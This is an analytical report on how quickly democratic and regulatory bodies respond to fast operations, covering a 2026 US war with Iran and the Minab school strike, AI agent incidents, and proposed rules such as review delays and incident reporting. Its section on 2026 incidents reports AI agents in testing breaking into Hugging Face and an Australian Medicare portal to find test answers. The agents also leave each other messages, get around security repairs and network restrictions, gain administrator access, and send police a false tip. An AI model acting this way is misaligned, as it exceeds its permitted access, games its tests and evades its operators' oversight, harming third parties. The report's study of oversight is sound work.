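The Senate's first vote on the war after the election went slightly worse for the war's opponents than the last one before it, because the newly elected senators had not yet taken office. Democrats will have larger majorities in the next Congress, with 56 senators and a projected 258 representatives. That is still 11 senators and 32 representatives short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Democrat John Fetterman has consistently voted against ending the war, so the war's opponents would probably need 12 Republican senators.

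A majority in Congress can get around the veto by not voting for new funds. The Pentagon had asked for $67 billion for the conflict, and Congress adjourned before the election without settling the request, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Kaine told Murray that Democrats were considering using the next stopgap funding bill, due by 11 December, to act against the war.

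Congress might not stop the war quickly by refusing the $67 billion. Senator Richard Blumenthal put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November, and the Pentagon had evidently paid for it out of other funds. Asked about a possible refusal, Trump said the United States would be "okay", according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. To force a withdrawal, Congress would probably have to forbid the use of existing money, and Trump could veto such a bill.

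Democrats also tried to impeach Hegseth in mid-November and failed. Representative Sara Jacobs, who supported the attempt, called the midterms a clear mandate to end the war, according to KPBS's *Acting Navy Secretary hearing offers glimpse of military oversight targets* (2026). The week after the failed attempt, another aircraft carrier arrived in the Middle East, and the Navy was telling crews to expect long deployments.

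On 1 December, Trump said he no longer needed an agreement with Iran and would keep the blockade "as long as we need". Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade. A ceasefire was holding, though Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) had called it fragile a day earlier. After 276 days, democratic feedback had still not ended the operation. The daily bombing had stopped long before, but the government could resume it at any time, as it had in June and July.

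### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings.

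An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore kept its old military classification for about seven more years. Staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Sources give different numbers of dead:

- Minab's prosecutor counted 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The prosecutor's total includes a teacher's unborn child.
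- Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.
- An AP report of June, carried in ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), gave more than 165.
- Iranian state television gave 168 in PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).
- Breaking Defense gave at least 175.

The prosecutor's list is the most detailed, but it comes from a government at war with the country that fired the missiles. In every count, most of the dead were children.

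Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. A preliminary review had found this likely by early March, and CENTCOM opened a full investigation that month. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report on the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand on 13 July. The next day, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. That week, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

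By autumn, officials were saying that investigators had nearly finished the main report months earlier. Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that it would not be published until after the midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had apparently still not appeared by early December. Voters therefore chose a new Congress without the government's account of the American targeting error that killed the most children this century, although officials had much of that account by the end of summer.

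The House Armed Services Committee put a clause in its annual defence bill requiring the Pentagon to submit the report within 30 days of completing it. The clause may achieve little, because the Pentagon can keep describing the investigation as ongoing, as it did in October. A fixed date for submitting the report would be harder to avoid.

A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September, before the Pentagon did. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, which killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission cannot compel anyone to act, and it had no access to the targeting staff.

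The Pentagon has also been slow to share its findings about American deaths. An Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists in Kuwait on 1 March, and the Army briefed at least three of the families only in mid-November. The Army has not published its report on the attack either, although CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted copy. The delay over Minab may therefore not be specific to AI or to foreign victims.

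### What is known about AI's part in the strike

No official body had publicly established what role AI played at Minab. The evidence that staff relied on it too much comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. They told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it was unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

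Both accounts could be true, because software can work as its contract requires while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. The wrong classification predated the war, so staff working by hand from the same database might have made the same mistake. But they would have spent hours on the lists instead of minutes, and someone might have looked at a recent picture.

Understaffing is at least as plausible a cause. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the error. If each review takes ten minutes, one person would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets. Ten people could do it in about two working days, a short delay for a war planned over months.

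Massie, a Republican, made these cuts part of his case for impeaching Hegseth. His resolution tied the strike to the dismantling of civilian protection and the removal of senior military lawyers. Both were decisions by a named official, which legislators can judge without access to the software.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. If so, Palantir corrected at least part of the process before Congress received the report. But the public cannot check how well the correction works, and the correction does not settle who should be held accountable for the deaths.

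### How much of the delay came from speed

Congress held its first votes five days after the first strikes. It took another 110 days to assemble a majority in both chambers, mostly because nearly all Republican senators supported the president. He had still not complied by 1 December, 161 days later and 276 days after the first strikes, and the disputed status of concurrent resolutions gave him a legal argument for refusing. Secrecy mattered less to these votes, since everyone knew about the war, but it kept the official account of Minab from the public throughout.

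The pace of the strikes may have lengthened some of these periods, but only indirectly. The bombing paused before the 60-day limit, so Johnson could argue that there was no war for Congress to stop. A slower campaign would probably still have been under way on 1 May, and Republicans who had promised to reconsider after 60 days would have had to decide.

Speed had a larger effect on what Congress could still prevent. The 1973 timetable gives the two chambers 36 days to pass a concurrent resolution. If members had introduced one on 28 February and used all 36 days, they would have finished on 5 April, when American forces had already hit nearly all of the 13,000 targets. No vote could have come in time to save the children at Minab, and only a vote within days, like the one after the September 2001 attacks, could have stopped most of the campaign.

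If the same 13,000 strikes had instead been spread evenly over a year, at about 36 a day, American forces would have carried out about 4,100 by the time Congress voted on 23 June, with almost 8,900 still to come. If Trump had ignored the resolution, as he in fact did, the slower pace would have prevented none of the remaining strikes.

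## How long it took to find and answer unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

The public knew about the war with Iran from its first day, but when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the public learned of it days or months later. For part of that time, the companies running the agents did not know either. These incidents mainly show how long it took people to find out. They cannot show how long a vote or an election would have taken to stop an intrusion, because the intrusions were over before any elected body could respond.

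An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The agents in the table were all in training or testing, and nobody had told them to do what they did.

| Agents and target | Act | Operator found out | Public found out | First official action | Binding measure in response, by late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July (from the victim), 21 July (from OpenAI) | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, begun in the summer | None |
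| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Agency takes the portal offline, 15 September | None, but the government has promised one |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | The same Federal Trade Commission inquiry | None |
| Anthropic, US visa applications | May to August | By 9 October | 9 October | White House tells companies to report incidents, 9 October | Legal force unclear |
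| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | None |

### The victim noticed first

Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, looking for answers to test questions they could not solve. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. It also went to the police without knowing whose model was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

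OpenAI, which operated the agents, took nine days to learn that they had been in Hugging Face's systems, though Hugging Face had shut them out in about two. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first effective alert to 19 July. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. In the meantime, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster.

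Hugging Face knew about the attack but did not know that it came from AI agents OpenAI was running, and OpenAI was unaware of the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July gave every company testing such agents a reason to check its own. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack four days later, after an alert from its own systems.

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even spread over five days, that is about 3,400 a day, or one every 25 seconds. Most did no lasting harm, but nobody could have reviewed them one by one as they happened.

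OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and an internal team noticed them in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were, and by 8 July the agents had got around the repairs made after that incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Most of the delay was therefore between people inside one company, and a faster detector might not have shortened it.

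### Ninety-eight days in Australia

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

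OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, day 55. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, day 84, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, day 98, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

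OpenAI was unaware of the incident for the first 55 of those 98 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling the government. The government accounts for the remaining 14. A duty to report incidents promptly could have removed most of the 29-day delay, but it would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew.

The government was also reluctant to publish. On 18 September, the security chief at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to make nothing public without mutual agreement. Officials had some reason for this, since they were still checking what the agent had done. But their reluctance meant that for several days voters depended on both the government and the company to be candid.

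OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, day 110. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone and had since learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### Other test incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Another Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia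 a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Shutting down the model would not stop police from acting on a tip they had already received.

Much less is known about Google's case. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, briefly mentions that in May a Gemini model reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, which is doubtful if Anthropic's incidents began in April.

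### What the companies stopped, and what governments did

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on the day of the alert but took longer to pause training. It isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs, and on 18 August announced a two-week pause in part of its training. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run. The company stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. AP instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI could halt its own work within days of choosing to, and could decide when to resume.

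The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may have acted sooner than its public confirmation suggested. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the inquiry had already been running for months. If it began before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, the breach cannot have prompted it.

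The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, 95 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports the agency's confirmation. The subpoenas require the companies to hand over marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, but cannot force them to change how they run their agents. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law that week, by Engadget's count.

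President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. On 9 October, after Anthropic had told the government about incidents involving its systems, the White House instructed companies to report such events. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) treats the instruction as mandatory. But according to MeriTalk, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still citing the visa applications on 17 October as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. A company that ignored the instruction might therefore have faced no legal penalty.

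Australia promised more on 10 November, day 145, when Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to disclose immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation itself is weaker. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it is only for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date. Legislation is due in 2027.

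The government did not publish the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the review had found "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But Kwon had accepted at the October hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email, which is hard to reconcile with Marles's claim. Voters cannot check that claim without the findings.

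### Dependence on the operator's candour

Computer owners and agent operators acted before any regulator did. Services Australia took its portal offline within six days of OpenAI's email, because it owned the portal and could switch it off. The bodies with power over OpenAI took months to act, and none had changed the company's legal obligations by late November.

OpenAI identified itself one day after tracing the Hugging Face attack, but waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about a separate incident. Differences in seriousness may explain some of the gap. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public, so someone else might have traced the attack to OpenAI, while nobody in Australia was looking. Two cases from one company prove little about its motives, although OpenAI was slower to disclose the incident that others were less likely to discover.

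Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news report. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach when they met. The same report says the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

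Even an honest operator cannot report an incident it has not found. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching old training and test records and discovered the Australian breach. If that attack had been less conspicuous, the Australian breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No parliament has these records, and few could afford to search them. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Its review went back to November 2025, so an act from that month discovered in October 2026 would have gone unnoticed for about 11 months.

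All of these acts were contained. OpenAI and Anthropic could still switch off their agents, and Albanese called the direct consequences of the Medicare breach minor. The dates therefore show how long it took to find and answer the acts, but they are not evidence that anything irreversible happened or that people were close to losing control of the agents.

They do suggest what would happen if an operator could not detect its agents. Discovery would then be up to the victims, and only one of the two victims with a detailed public timeline noticed anything. At the pace recorded at Hugging Face, an agent that kept going for the 84 days before Australia heard from OpenAI would have taken about 286,000 steps. (The Medicare agent did nothing of the kind, and most such steps would be failed attempts.)

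If the operator could see its agents but not stop them, it could still warn people, but each recipient would have to protect its own systems, and the warning might not come fast enough. According to HeadTopics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times that long.

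### Models change while inquiries are under way

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside an independent study by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. By then the company was already preparing a more capable model, Astra, which it said it began releasing eight days later, on 3 September. By the end of September it had postponed the launch of a still newer model over safety concerns. When Kwon answered questions in Sydney about the conduct of the model that OpenAI had isolated in July, the company's customers were already moving to another.

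Suppose a company replaces its best model every three months. Australia's rapid review took at most two months, so the model it studied could still be in use when it finished. The American task force's 120 days are long enough for one replacement, and an inquiry as long as Chilcot's, which took 83 months, is long enough for 27.

Some findings would remain useful after a model is replaced. On one of the tests that led to the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI identifies this persistence as one cause of the breach. A company can apply this lesson by giving agents an acceptable way to stop, whichever model it uses. The missed warnings in May also offer a lesson about management that will still apply when the software changes. But the rate at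 which one model cheats or cooperates with other agents is weak evidence about its successor, which may have had different training, so regulators would need to run new tests.

The Australian committee sent Albanese advice on 12 October, six days after hearing from Kwon and before finishing its inquiry. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI that could review new regulation quickly. Parliament would at least save the time it takes to set up a new inquiry after each incident.

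## Rules that act before or during an operation

Voters who learn of an operation after it has ended can influence only later operations. A legislature can set limits before an operation begins, or require limits that take effect while it is under way. Such rules can keep pace with the operation, but legislators have to write them before they know what it will be like. In the United States, the executive can rewrite many of the existing rules on its own.

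### Authority that runs out

An elected body can authorise an operation in advance and limit its targets, place and duration. It then judges and decides before the first strike, so those steps no longer add to the feedback delay. In September 2013 a US Senate committee drafted such an authorisation for Syria, but the full Senate never voted on it. The draft would have allowed 60 days of force, with one possible extension of 30 days, and ruled out ground troops for combat.

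Limits on targets are only as reliable as the data used to apply them. A rule allowing strikes only on military sites would not have protected the school at Minab, because the targeting database still listed it as part of a base.

When the authority or funding for a war has an expiry date, the government needs votes to continue the war, rather than opponents needing votes to stop it. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. In 1993, after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Congress cut off money for most operations in Somalia from 31 March 1994, and the troops left by then. President Clinton had already chosen that date, so Congress was holding him to his own plan rather than imposing a new one.

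Renewal can become routine. In March 1956 the French Assembly voted special powers for Algeria. They lapsed with the cabinet that held them, and deputies renewed them for each of the next two cabinets. Every US president since 1979 has renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran that year. A president can also claim that the Constitution already lets him act, or pay for a war out of other funds, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

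Congress could attach conditions to the Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 to bring the military's drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to consult Congress about its powers by 31 December 2026. But according to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the command could start work with powers that Congress never voted on.

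Calendar limits are weak against fast operations. All 13,000 strikes in the first phase of the war with Iran fit within the 60 days allowed by the War Powers Resolution. A limit on the number of strikes would run out sooner the faster a force used it, so it would cap the harm done before a halt at any pace. If Congress had authorised 2,000 targets, the authority would have lapsed after little more than 100 hours, with about 11,000 targets still to come. However, an enemy who learned the number might try to outlast it, and commanders might save their strikes for the largest targets. Congress would probably also have renewed the authority, since it rejected attempts to stop the war that same week.

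### A minimum time for human review

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for human review before an autonomous system attacks. The rule would slow attacks rather than speed up the public's response to them. Operational commanders could waive it if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must act sooner. Human approval would become the default, and anyone wanting to remove it would have to justify doing so.

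The number comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. The group's essay *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* takes an upper bound from research on identifying friends and enemies in combat, where identification got much worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late.

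Neither the driving research nor the combat research covers the task of approving a strike. A driver watches a road, whereas someone approving a strike must judge whether a file is accurate. The combat research was about outdated information, not time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that directly relevant research is scarce and that time alone does not guarantee proper oversight, which also requires training and a well-designed screen.

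Five seconds is much shorter than review times that already worry people. The Israeli officer who called himself a rubber stamp said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The rule would limit one reviewer to 720 targets an hour, so two reviewers could keep up with Maven's ceiling of 1,000.

The wording of a required delay matters more than its length. The essay's version requires five seconds between the machine's recommendation and the attack. If software recommends 50 targets at once, the same five seconds cover all of them, and the reviewer has a tenth of a second for each. To prevent this, the law would have to require five seconds of a person's attention for every target.

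The exclusions are also a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to argue for its rule, but would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions. The battery that shot down the F-18 was responding to a false missile track, so its crew would probably have fallen under the exemption. Whether the rule applies would depend on the software's classification of the target, which can contain the error the rule is meant to catch.

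### The weapons directive and nuclear weapons

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input before continuing. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

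The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". By 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, no weapon had been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense. The outlet also found that the 2023 update added no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed to DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive does not cover cyber operations. It also does not treat a chain of targeting software as a weapon, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing that gap.

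On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be controllable, but its main purpose is to speed up adoption. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would prevent harm if the revision cut testing or human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian deaths (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Military Times was still citing the 2023 text that month.

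Other Pentagon documents point towards less human control. A revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April without public notice, looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. That reply can be consistent with the doctrine, which describes future systems rather than current ones.

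Compliance with existing guidance is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which staff are supposed to follow but which is not a binding instruction.

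Nuclear weapons have a stricter rule. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear strategy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control that decision. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such a decision, but set no penalty.

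A 2024 White House framework also forbade agencies from using AI to remove the human from these steps. Trump's memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that framework. The memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it also ordered a classified annex. The statute remains in force. These rules preserve the chance that someone like Stanislav Petrov will doubt a false alarm, but they give neither Congress nor voters a part in the decision.

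### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have used automatic stops for decades. The best-known test of them came on 6 May 2010 and lasted less than half an hour. American markets had been falling all day over fears about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's software began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total.

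The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and longer-term investors had tried to sell 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors would buy. In the last four and a half minutes of this selling, the price fell more than 5%.

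At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built in the pause to stop one fall in price from setting off another. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The pause gave other traders time to react but did not stop the original seller. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

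The rebound began with the pause, according to the regulators' slides (CFTC and SEC, 2010), but one event cannot show that buyers would have stayed away without the pause.

The pause did not protect individual shares, which traded on other exchanges. Many buyers there had withdrawn, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent while others sold for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from those of moments before. Most prices had recovered by 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel the trades that exceeded the 60% threshold, but people who had sold at half price were not compensated.

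| Time since the selling began | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 minutes 28 seconds | Automatic pause in E-Mini trading |
| 28 minutes | Most share prices have recovered |
| Same evening | Exchanges cancel the most extreme trades |
| 12 days | Preliminary official report |
| 5 weeks | Regulators approve pauses for individual shares |
| 21 weeks | Final official report |
| 5 years | Prosecutors charge a trader with manipulation |

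The preliminary report could come out after 12 days (Gensler and Schapiro, *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*, 2010) because the markets had kept nearly complete records. Investigators had data on 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day (Euromoney, *FX comment*, 2010).

Regulators changed the rules before the CFTC and SEC published their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing these pauses with moving price limits, outside which no trade can take place.

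The pause had worked without anyone knowing why prices were falling, and even with all that data, the cause remained in dispute. The New York Times reported in 2010 that investigators had found no market manipulation behind the plunge. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating E-Mini prices on that day and others. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists disagree about how much he contributed to the plunge.

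### What a war lacks

One exchange ran the market in E-Minis, and everyone who traded there had accepted its rules, so its computers could stop all of them at once. In a war, each side can stop only its own weapons, and the side that pauses first lets the other act without a response. A mild form of this problem occurred during the flash crash, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares but other exchanges carried on and orders could go to them instead.

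The losses were also financial, so the exchanges could reverse them by cancelling trades, which is impossible with deaths. Some cyber operations are closer to the market case because a victim with good backups can restore deleted data, although backups can't undo the theft of secrets.

A force can still build automatic stops into its weapons. International law already requires one for some landmines. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that a party scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and almost none may still work after 120. A targeting system could also halt automatically after a friendly-fire incident, or when reviewers suddenly start rejecting more of its proposals. The force would then lose no time noticing the problem and deciding to stop, though the public might know nothing about it.

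Such stops can fail if a commander switches them off or if they interrupt a working defence during an attack. On 24 August 2015, the new price limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. A stop also needs somebody to keep measuring the right thing, and some officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

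The company that makes the software could also act as a check, as OpenAI did for its own agents. Trump's memorandum deliberately removes this check by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. There is a democratic argument for this, since voters did not elect the company. But it leaves the executive as the only body able to stop the system quickly, even when the executive itself needs restraining.

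### Incident reports and evaluators inside companies

Reporting duties shorten the time it takes officials to learn of an incident. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

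OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it. A 15-day limit would have cut that delay by two weeks and a 72-hour limit by almost four, if the rule had required notifying the victim and covered this kind of incident. California's law probably would not have covered the breach, because its definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the breach caused no known injury. A company also has to decide whether an incident meets the definition.

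Some proposals would extend reporting to the armed forces. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told a congressional commission that the Pentagon should disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved, according to Military Times. A bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write parts of the weapons directive into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. Such reports need records, but the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that funding for the department's civilian-harm data platform had ended.

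Evaluators inside AI companies could help with incidents that the company has not noticed or does not want to disclose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed the company to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators might see logs months before the public learns of an incident. They would still depend on what the company shows them, and might misread it, as OpenAI's staff did when they first noticed their agents' messages in May.

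| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year limit on army funding | Constitution | Nobody, but Congress can keep renewing the money |
| Human action in carrying out a nuclear order | Statement of policy in a statute | Congress can repeal it; it has no penalty |
| Directive on autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy, under revision | Pentagon leaders can waive or rewrite it |
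| Five-second review | Proposal | Commanders, with notice to Congress |
| State duties to report AI incidents | Law in California; from January in New York | Companies judge first whether an incident counts |
| White House instruction to report AI incidents | Legal force unclear | The White House |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Pledge | The company |

Congress may turn some policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require human judgement and ultimate human responsibility for autonomous weapons. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in that year's bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

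### Objections

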